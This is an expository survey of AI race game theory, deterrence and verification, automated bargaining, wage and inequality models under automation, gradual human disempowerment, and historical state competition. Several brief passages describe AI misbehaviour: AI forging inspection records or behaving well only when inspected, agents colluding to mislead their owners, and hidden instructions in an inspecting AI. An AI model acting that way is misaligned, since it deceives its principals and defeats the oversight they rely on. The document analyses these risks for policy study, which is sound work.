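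When the prize is close, two teams of the same type share it, but two careless teams reach it *s* times as fast as two careful ones. Careful behaviour is therefore better for the group when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. It spreads through the population only if *p* exceeds a higher threshold. Counting the prize as 1, a careful team wins half of it against another careful team and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 0.5. A careless team wins the whole prize against a careful team and half against another careless one, for a total of 1.5, and does so *s* times as fast. Careful behaviour therefore spreads when 0.5 is greater than 1.5*s*(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 1 − 1/(3*s*).

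If carelessness makes teams 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but carelessness spreads. With a risk of 0.75 and a race of 100 steps, careless teams made up 81% of the simulated population on average. When the race took a million steps, they made up only 13% to 20%, because the prize mattered less than the benefits along the way and teams had time to punish careless opponents by copying them. Han and colleagues conclude that talk of imminent AGI could itself reduce safety. They also warn against regulating a race in which the risk is below the lower threshold, although their model counts only the careless team's losses, not harm to bystanders.

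### Races in which everyone shares the danger

A disaster from AGI might harm every country, including those that were careful. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include this risk in a model of two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

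Suppose one country knows that its rival will not accelerate. Accelerating alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it loses *c* by doing so. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. The following figures are illustrative, and *x* is 0.2 throughout.

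| Situation | *A* − *B* | *c* | Gain from accelerating alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize, moderate danger | 80 | 10 | 24 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Large prize, great danger | 80 | 40 | 24 | Stag hunt |
| Small prize, moderate danger | 20 | 10 | 6 | Stag hunt |

Even in a stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because the harm *c* will occur anyway and holding back only lowers its own chance of being first. Disagreement about the danger can therefore lead both countries to accelerate. Suppose the prize is large, and one government believes that *c* is 40 while the other believes it is 10. The less worried government accelerates whatever its rival does, so the more worried one has no reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way, but acknowledge that real governments may not.

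They also consider a race over many rounds, where AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. If each country picks one pace for the whole race, its returns before AGI arrives can make restraint worthwhile. In the first row of the table, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives. To offset this, caution must earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is easier when countries can punish acceleration later, but this also depends on AGI being unlikely to arrive soon.

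Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models competition between the United States and China. In a single round, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding any one of breakthrough weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. In Fearon's 2018 model, by contrast, repetition helps because states can retaliate later. The two results are compatible if a breakthrough could leave the victim unable to retaliate.

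### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a national race often argue, then racing to build it is irrational. If a project threatened to make nuclear deterrence useless, rivals would have reason to attack it before completion. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people directing it could overpower their own country's institutions, including a democracy that the race was meant to protect.

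Katzke and Futerman therefore model the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They give each state 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 0 if it cooperates alone and 1 if both defect. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above about 11%. In the earlier stag hunt, where mutual cooperation was worth 3, the threshold was 50%. Researchers chose the payoffs in every model described here. Nobody has measured how governments value winning an AI race against losing one, and doing so would be hard before AGI exists. The models can show what follows from a belief about the stakes, but they provide no evidence that the belief is correct.

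Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so racing carries the smaller risk. Inspections that reduced the 20% chance to below 10% would make holding back the better choice, which is why verification is central to their proposal.

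The two RAND prisoner's dilemma models and *The Manhattan Trap* could use the same estimates of danger and still reach different answers, because they deal with different kinds of restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will build AGI regardless, so restraint only slows the race. Katzke and Futerman consider an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose sole possession is worth 100, while losing the race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. A country that races while its rival holds back has an 80% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 30% chance of disaster, so racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. Slowing down together gives each country an even chance of finishing first, worth at most 50, so it races. If it could instead preserve the present situation, and valued that at 70, it would hold back.

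Fearon rejects the premise of a decisive advantage, arguing in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would need a huge number of untested steps to go right, and a country facing perfect missile defences could still smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. If he is correct, the prize is smaller and the countries may be in the situation in the table's last row. Restraint can therefore make sense if AGI would be overwhelmingly dangerous, but also if it would change the military balance little. The case for racing is strongest when the prize is large and the danger is moderate.

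Governments would act on their beliefs about that prize, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon's argument can reduce the risk only if governments on both sides find it convincing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, then even without a signed agreement they might prevent each other from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly interfering with training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data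 centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would respond at each stage, place data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

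How reliable the threat must be depends on how much a state would gain from a monopoly and lose from a failed attempt. Suppose the state would gain 100 from a monopoly and lose 10 if it failed. Trying is worthwhile unless rivals have a better than 91% chance of stopping the project. If the state would lose 100 by failing, perhaps because the attacks would extend beyond data centres, a chance just above 50% is enough to deter it. Harsher threats therefore deter more reliably, but an attack made by mistake would also do more damage. The threat becomes less credible if AI progress comes to depend more on algorithms and less on huge, visible data centres.

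Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of such attacks means racing could lead to war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would keep anyone from racing. Both can be true, since deterrence might prevent most attempts to race but still end in war when it failed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His approach would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but it would give less protection to a state that doubts its rival's assurances.

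### Better verification

AI might help rivals check each other's promises. Inspections often involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see military secrets. This trade-off is most severe when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and it is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI has both features and so lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but expect a superintelligence project to be easier to distinguish and isolate. Their proposal depends heavily on that difference, which might disappear if companies could develop superintelligence gradually from ordinary commercial systems.

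Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine code and records inside a facility and report only whether the facility complied. The operators could then erase the system, so that, unlike a human inspector, it would retain nothing it had seen. Both sides would need confidence that the system had no hidden instructions and that it had seen the real records. They would also need other assurance that no undeclared facility existed, since the system could not detect a data centre it was never shown.

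### Agents that can read each other's code

Another possible advantage of software agents over human negotiators is that they could show each other their decision procedures. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) models a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

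A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because it defects against a program that behaves the same way but contains one extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes a less fragile agent, which cooperates if it can prove that the other agent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such agents can each find this proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They can therefore cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, and they will still defect against an agent that always defects.

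These results solve the commitment problem in the models, which assume that the program a player reveals is the one that will act. In practice, a government or company could reveal one AI system and use another, or change the system after signing. Current AI systems also consist largely of billions of learned numbers, from which nobody can prove much about future behaviour. The results would not apply to real agents without trustworthy hardware and far better methods for analysing AI systems.

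### Automated bargaining

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, proposes a less demanding use of AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, polluters and the people they harm could reach a deal that benefits them all. In practice, they rarely do so because finding each other, negotiating and enforcing the deal cost too much. Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that can do this work instantly. A delivery lorry's agent might pay residents so that the lorry can drive past the home of a child with asthma, or choose another route if their price is too high. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could jointly demand compensation for its emissions.

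In Scott Alexander's fish-farming example, each farmer gains by switching off his own filter, so they all end up earning nothing. To avoid this, their agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if every farmer joins. A farmer who refused would block the contract and earn nothing, so he would have a reason to sign. He could still cheat after signing, but automatically losing a deposit larger than his gain from cheating could remove the temptation.

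Other writers also expect bargaining costs to fall. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists that is mainly about digital markets, predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisages agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. These are expectations about how agents will work, and lower bargaining costs would not guarantee everyone a faithful agent.

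Reducing the time and money that negotiation takes helps most when thousands of people need to agree. Two superpowers can already afford diplomats, and they fail to agree for the reasons Fearon identified. An agent might describe its owner's wishes precisely, but the owner could still tell it to exaggerate them. Fearon notes in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that no procedure can guarantee honest answers in every kind of collective decision, however intelligent its designer. Krier also acknowledges that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. A deposit can bind a fish farmer because a court or payment system can enforce it, but it doesn't bind a government that controls both.

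### Deception and collusion

The tools that help rivals make agreements can also help them cheat. AI could forge the records that an inspector examines or design a system that behaves well only when it detects an inspection. A reader's comment published by the Cosmos Institute raises a related objection to Krier's proposal, that people with more powerful agents could trick the payment system or bribe those who enforce the rules. If rich people had the best agents, easier bargaining might increase their advantage. Inspectors would also improve, but none of the models shows whether they would improve faster than deceivers.

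Successful cooperation can also be harmful. The condition for sustaining it applies to two companies that want to fix prices, where *T* is the profit from secretly undercutting the other, *R* is the profit from the cartel and *P* is the profit from open competition. Detecting cheating faster makes a cartel more stable, just as it does an arms agreement. AI agents that can verify each other's intentions might also agree to mislead their owners, who could not follow the negotiation. Vaynman and Volpe propose a form of collusion, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards distinguishing military from civilian systems. Such a group could make a race safer for its members, but it could also keep competitors out, and outsiders would have no say in which it did.

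## Economic models of human income and influence

Agreements between rivals protect those who have something to offer or withhold. For most people, that is their work, which employers pay for and governments tax. Economists have begun to model what would happen to wages if machines could do all of this work. Their results differ mainly because they assume different things about which tasks, if any, machines still cannot do, how fast capital accumulates and what else is scarce.

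### Wages as automation nears completion

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others.

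Automation has two opposing effects on wages. Spreading machines over more tasks raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also leaves workers with fewer tasks to share, which makes labour less scarce. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second near the end. Let *K* be the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). From then on, people and machines do some of the same tasks, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

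This example applies Korinek and Suh's formula with *L* = 1, *K* = 10 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If *a* is the share of tasks that are automated, output is *Y* = 1/(*a*²/10 + (1 − *a*)²) and the wage is (1 − *a*)²*Y*². Both expressions hold until *a* reaches 10/11, or about 91%.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
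|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks at about 70% automation and then falls by nearly four fifths, although output never falls. More capital can delay the drop. At 80% automation, doubling capital, *K*, from 10 to 20 raises the wage from 3.7 to 7.7. Once machines can do everything, the same doubling raises output from 11 to 21 but leaves the wage at 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, which workers lose if automation is complete.

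They simulate four scenarios. Under "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always remain, and wages rise indefinitely at about the pace of the past century. In two AGI scenarios, task complexity has an upper limit, and machines can perform even the most complex task after either 20 years or five, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth is about ten times as fast, but wages collapse as automation nears completion. In the fourth, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains and wages recover once enough capital has built up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes in an overview of these scenarios that wages can also decline if automation proceeds too quickly, even if full automation never comes.

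The only scenario in which wages don't collapse is therefore the one in which AGI never arrives. Even with AGI, though, wages could hold up if people insist on human priests, judges and other workers whom machines could replace. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep labour scarce. Deliberately slowing automation would also help workers, but society would forgo a growing fraction of output. If supplies of minerals or other materials were fixed, growth would stall and wages would still collapse.

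### The computing cost of a worker

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AGI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which the economy can grow without. Machines must eventually do all the bottleneck work, because any part that only people did would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and would hold back growth.

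A worker's wage then approaches *A* × *C*, where *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces and *C* is the computing power needed to replicate the most computation-heavy task the worker can do. A worker who does that task frees *C* units for other uses, so the work is worth *A* × *C* to an employer. Supplementary jobs that remain human pay less than this, because employers would automate them if the wage were higher. If the chips and electricity that could replace a worker cost $5 a day, no employer would pay the worker more than $5, even if food and rent cost more.

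Wages stop growing while output continues to rise with computing power, so labour's share of income approaches zero, though this could take some time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and one human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, 8.2 billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers, and computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times before labour's maximum share fell to half. Another seven doublings would bring it below 1%. The comparison is crude, since a machine might need much more or much less computation than a brain to replicate a person's work.

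Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they did before. If their old output were greater than their new wages, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently. Their new wages must therefore be at least as high as their old output. The argument requires that people and computing power be the only scarce resources. Otherwise the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land too, but workers who own no land would not receive the rents.

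His result looks more hopeful than Korinek and Suh's partly because he compares the final wage with the wage in an economy that has no computing power. In the table above, the wage is 1 in both cases and 4.7 in between. Workers today owe much of their pay to machines that complement them, so a return to the wage in the first row would be a severe loss, even though it would be no lower than the wage without computing power.

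How automation unfolds also matters for workers. If computing power is the bottleneck, tasks are automated gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If algorithms are the bottleneck and computers are plentiful, each breakthrough can suddenly displace an occupation. Workers whose tasks are automated last earn a large premium, then lose it abruptly.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model to account for the enormous amounts of computation often needed for seeing, moving and handling objects, which people do easily. People could therefore keep doing the physical bottleneck work for a long time, which would keep labour's share of income above zero. This work would remain human forever only if total computing power were limited or if no amount of it could do the work. Restrepo's definition of AGI rules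 out the second case. The first might hold, but the incomes of workers such as plumbers and carers would then depend on a permanent shortage of computing power.

### Living on ownership

In the last row of the table, output is 11 and the wage is 1. The other 10 goes to whoever owns the capital. Korinek and Suh model a single representative household that owns everything, so its income rises elevenfold while its wage returns to its starting level. A family with an average share of the capital would also be far richer, even without working, while a family with no capital would have only the wage. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns.

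If governments did neither, small differences in saving could matter a great deal. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Thomas Piketty's theory of ever-growing inequality was probably wrong about the past but could be right about a world with advanced AI. Until now, wealthy people who accumulated machines also raised the demand for workers, so wages rose and the returns on further machines fell. If machines replace workers completely, this limit on inequality disappears. They concluded that a highly progressive global tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

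Suppose all wealth earns 8% a year. A family with $100,000 spends 6% of its wealth each year, and a billionaire spends 1%. After 50 years, the family's wealth has grown 2.7-fold and the billionaire's 29-fold, so the billionaire is about 110,000 times as rich as the family, up from 10,000 times. The family lives better than before but controls a much smaller share of the economy.

Objections to the essay concern different steps in this argument. Machines may not replace labour completely. Rich owners may give their money away or divide it among many heirs. If land or energy limits growth, landowners may gain more than owners of computers. A deeper difficulty is that both the prediction and the proposed remedy assume that governments will keep enforcing human property rights and taxing the very rich. Owners who contribute neither work nor military service would have to rely on the rest of society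 to respect their property rights, though whether such rights could be part of a lasting order is a separate question.

### The cost of a global basic income

Paying $10 a day to each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $30 trillion a year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) puts the world economy at roughly $100 trillion, so the payments would take about 30% of it, or 25% if output were $120 trillion. This is the gross cost. The net transfer would be smaller, because people who paid more in tax than they received would be returning their own payment.

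Paying for this today would require an enormous rise in taxation in most countries, but it would become easier if the economy grew. If annual output were ten times today's $100 trillion, the same payment would take 3% of it. The economy would reach that size in about 78 years at 3% annual growth, or about 13 years at 20%.

Ten dollars a day per person comes to $14,600 a year for a family of four, which would transform life in a poor country but not cover rent in many rich cities. Its value also depends on prices. If AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity, a payment fixed in dollars could buy less food and housing each year, even as computing and entertainment became nearly free. A payment fixed as a share of output would grow with the economy, giving people both a living and a constant share of total spending.

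### Taxing capital that can move

Competition between countries could make it hard to raise tax revenue from AI capital. Suppose this capital earns $60 trillion a year and two countries each host half of it. If both tax the profits at 50%, each collects $15 trillion. If the first country cuts its rate to 40% and all the capital moves there, it collects $24 trillion and the second collects nothing. The second can then cut its rate to 30% and collect $18 trillion, which is more than the $12 trillion it would collect by matching the 40% rate. If this continues, the rate falls until the revenue barely covers the cost of hosting the machines. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries would collect more under an enforced minimum rate.

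Real data centres are less mobile than this. A government can tax an existing one because moving it is expensive, but the owner may build the next one elsewhere, and AI hardware needs frequent replacement, which gives owners regular chances to relocate. Governments can also tax owners where they live or sales where the customers live. Both taxes are harder to escape than a tax on machines, but very rich owners can emigrate, and a sales tax raises less if AI companies mostly sell to one another in other countries.

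In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. A tax at that rate would pay for the $10 basic income only if taxable profits reached $200 trillion, about twice the world output used in the earlier comparison. Most recipients would also live in countries that host little computing power, since the United States dominates the world's AI capacity. A uniform tax rate would stop countries undercutting each other but would not oblige the countries hosting the computing power to share the revenue.

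### What an efficient market would guarantee

The first welfare theorem is the usual reason to hope that a market economy serves people well however production is organised. It states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. To prove this, suppose some other feasible outcome were better for one person and no worse for anyone else. That person's part of it would have to cost more than they can afford, or they would have chosen it already. No one else's part could cost less than what they have now. The alternative would therefore cost more in total, at current prices, than everything the economy can produce, so it cannot be feasible.

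This reasoning assumes that people choose for themselves and machines are only tools. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems also buy, sell and persuade. He sets seven conditions:

- Institutions settle in advance whose welfare counts.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- AI delegates choose what their owners would want, or the market accounts for the cost of the difference.
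- Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or facing regulation.
- Buyers can verify the origin, quality, liability and alignment of what they buy.
- No participant is powerful enough to set prices.
- Everyone's welfare varies smoothly with what they have, and a little more of something would always improve it.

Perrier gives three examples of how the theorem's conditions could fail. A shopping agent trained on noisy feedback may buy what scores well instead of what its owner needs. A company may sell a service cheaply while reshaping its customers' wishes, so that they appear satisfied with something they would not have wanted before. AI-generated certificates may become so convincing that genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. In each case, supply can equal demand in every market while customers are worse off than they could be. When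 a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the outcome is efficient, though it may still be.

Even if all seven conditions hold, the outcome may still be terrible for most people. If one owner receives 99.9% of all income and everyone else shares the rest, the outcome is efficient because taking a dollar from the owner would make the owner worse off. Efficiency also depends on whose welfare is counted. If the law recognized AI systems as beings with welfare, sending nearly all energy to them could be efficient for the same reason.

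The second welfare theorem is the traditional answer to this problem. Under stronger assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then leaving the market alone. In a companion paper, Perrier argues that advanced AI makes these assumptions harder to meet too. AI systems can copy or modify themselves, which makes it unclear who should receive a transfer, and their abilities may exceed those of the institutions that have to check the results. Money also can't compensate for the loss of some rights. It might make up for a lost job, but for many people no amount would make up for losing all say in how they are governed. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a good distribution is possible, and a government must still be willing to pursue it.

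### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* concerns whether governments would continue to want it. Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. Besides the competitive disadvantage of human oversight, they point out that firms can copy AI workers and need not pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions for them. Students and companies that expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes people less competitive sooner. As wages dwindle, people lose the influence they have through consumer choice and strikes.

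Their chart of this process shows wages rising and then collapsing. The blogger lydianottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the chart follows only one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which task complexity has an upper limit. This is a good reason to doubt that the economic step is inevitable, but a weaker one once AGI exists, because the scenario without that limit depends on there still being tasks that machines can't do.

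Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a successful belief could become. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most cultural material. Their small early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about it entered the training data of later AI models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. AI could also test millions of messages to find those that people cannot resist, and provide companions more patient than any friend.

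States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders or sympathise with protesters, and a government could use AI surveillance to stop a protest before it began. Laws drafted and interpreted by machines might become too complex for citizens to follow without a machine's help. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to choose which laws to pass and to interpret existing ones.

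People normally use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for a government that regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such corrections can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose citizens without wages persuade the state to support them from taxes on AI profits. They would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needs them for revenue, and if it later ignored them, they would have no taxes or labour to withhold. If they ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, they give it more control over what they hear about the state.

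In relative disempowerment, people keep their comforts but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare its cultural side to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more elaborate and widely available than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within the modern states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities, and the state might also treat them as a security risk. A basic income could keep people fed while it lasted, but it would do little about their loss of influence. That loss makes absolute disempowerment more likely, because people without influence cannot stop a later government from ending the payments.

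### Ownership, advisers and resistance

If people own the AI companies, profits can replace some of their lost wages, and their spending still directs production. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital could keep people wealthy, but expect AI systems to make more of the decisions and control more of the resources. Broad ownership with real voting rights could resist this shift better than state payments could. Ownership would have to be broad because if a thousand families owned nearly everything, human owners might still control the economy while most people had no influence on it.

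AI advisers could help with the complexity. A citizen's adviser might explain a law, expose a manipulative advertisement or find others with the same complaint. Perrier's paper on the first theorem bounds what a person risks by trusting one. If the adviser picks the affordable option it values most, its owner loses at most twice the largest difference between their valuations of any affordable option. On a scale of 0 to 100, if the adviser never misjudges an option by more than 5 points, the owner loses at most 10. The bound is reassuring only if the owner can tell how large the difference is, and people would find that hardest to check on the subjects where they need advice. Even a good adviser doesn't give people leverage. Workers might learn from one that a new law will hurt them, but their strike still wouldn't matter to an employer who no longer needs them.

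Jedlička's critique, published in August 2026, challenges the assumption that people would let matters reach that point. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The direct effect of both was often short-lived. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may be better placed because many are skilled professionals, and he points to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He also expects the AI industry's defenders to organise. Employees, suppliers and investors who depend on the industry for their income could form a bloc, and the two sides might fight openly.

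He adds that countries will probably follow different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of labour protection than the United States, and China's ruling party keeps tighter control of its economy, so one region might limit automation while another encouraged it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". But the more cautious countries would still have rivals that automated freely, and a party that controls AI tightly would not necessarily use it to give citizens more influence.

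People have the most power to resist while their work is still essential, but that is also when wages may be rising and the danger is easiest to dismiss. In the table, pay peaks at 70% automation, when labour still receives 65% of income. At 80%, pay is still higher than it was at 50%, but labour's share has dropped to 38%. Workers who waited for living standards to fall before organising would begin with much less leverage than they had at the peak. Jedlička's point that expectations can set off a conflict before the technology arrives suggests that resistance based on a forecast could come early enough to work.

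## The historical record of rivalry between societies

Workers have had leverage over rulers partly because rulers needed people to compete with rivals abroad. Societies have competed for land, trade and military power for thousands of years, with mixed results for their people. Competition spread farming, which probably made many people sicker, and later it helped produce states that schooled their populations and let them vote.

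### The spread of farming

Almost everyone lived by foraging 12,000 years ago, and farming later became the normal way of life on every inhabited continent except Australia. Assadi attributes much of this change to fights over land, which the larger farming populations usually won. Foragers then had to move away, take up farming or die.

Farmers could be less healthy than foragers and still defeat them because there were more of them. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and a quarter of either group can fight. The farmers have 250 fighters and the foragers have 25. Even if hunger and disease make each farmer only half as effective in battle, the farmers are five times as strong.

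Most of the evidence about early farmers' health comes from skeletons, which often show more tooth decay and more signs of anaemia and infection than those of earlier foragers. This evidence can mislead because many diseases mark bone only if the patient lives long enough, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, nevertheless said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the median person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

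Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity and Stone Age people had no way to decide together. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow gave choice a larger role in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that people in the Middle East experimented with crops for about 3,000 years, often as a sideline to foraging, before coming to depend on farming.

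Both accounts can be right about different stages. Ancient DNA suggests that the first farmers in the Middle East descended largely from local foragers, who must have taken up farming themselves. In much of Europe, incoming farmers replaced most of the earlier population. Even people who chose to farm did not necessarily choose the long-term result. A family could plant grain to get through the next winter without wanting its descendants to live on little else. We can only guess whether the foragers would have rejected that result, since they left no record of their wishes. Many people alive today might approve of it, because cities and modern medicine depend on farming.

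### Why sovereign states outlasted their rivals

A merchant in fourteenth-century Europe might owe taxes to a king, live under the laws of a self-governing town and answer to a church court. Over the following centuries, territorial states with a single final authority displaced most of these overlapping powers. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) explains why such states outlasted city-leagues and city-states.

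Part of his explanation is that a king with final authority could make trade within the state cheaper by standardising coins, weights and courts. The king could also stop towns from enjoying the kingdom's protection without paying for it. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas, had no comparable authority. Each town kept its own laws and could ignore the League's common policy.

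The rest of the explanation is that sovereign states were easier for outsiders to deal with. A king could make a treaty on behalf of a defined territory, but foreign rulers could not be sure which towns a promise from the Hanseatic League bound. The League even avoided giving the English a complete list of its members. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other sovereigns, which gave towns and lords reason to join a sovereign state or copy one. City-states such as Venice had borders and a government that could sign treaties, so they fitted into this system better than the League did. Venice stayed independent until 1797, although Italian city-states generally ruled conquered towns as subjects without fully integrating them.

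In this account, competition favoured the ability to make believable promises as well as to fight. That is mildly encouraging for rivals that face a commitment problem after AGI, but less so for citizens, because a sovereign can bind them to a treaty without consulting them.

The worldwide spread of sovereign states also provides less evidence for selection than their number suggests, because today's nearly 200 states are not independent cases of the same institution outcompeting its rivals. Spruyt points out in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that the European model displaced its rivals in Europe and was then transplanted to other continents. States elsewhere formed more quickly, under strong outside pressure and in a very different international setting.

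### War and the growth of the state

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that war made the state and the state made war. Rulers who wanted to fight needed money, so they set up offices to count people, value property and collect taxes. Wealthy subjects could bargain before they paid, and some obtained parliaments or legal rights in return. The offices outlasted the wars. Rulers who raised too little money lost land to those who raised more.

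*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* disputes a central step in this argument. Leaders have rivals at home as well as abroad, so they try to gather as many resources as they can whether or not a foreign army threatens them. Foreign threats may therefore explain less of the growth in taxation than Tilly thought. The paper also finds that competition produces larger but more decentralised empires where states are sparsely packed. In dense systems, it produces larger and more centralised states if independence is worth having, and it speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to govern directly.

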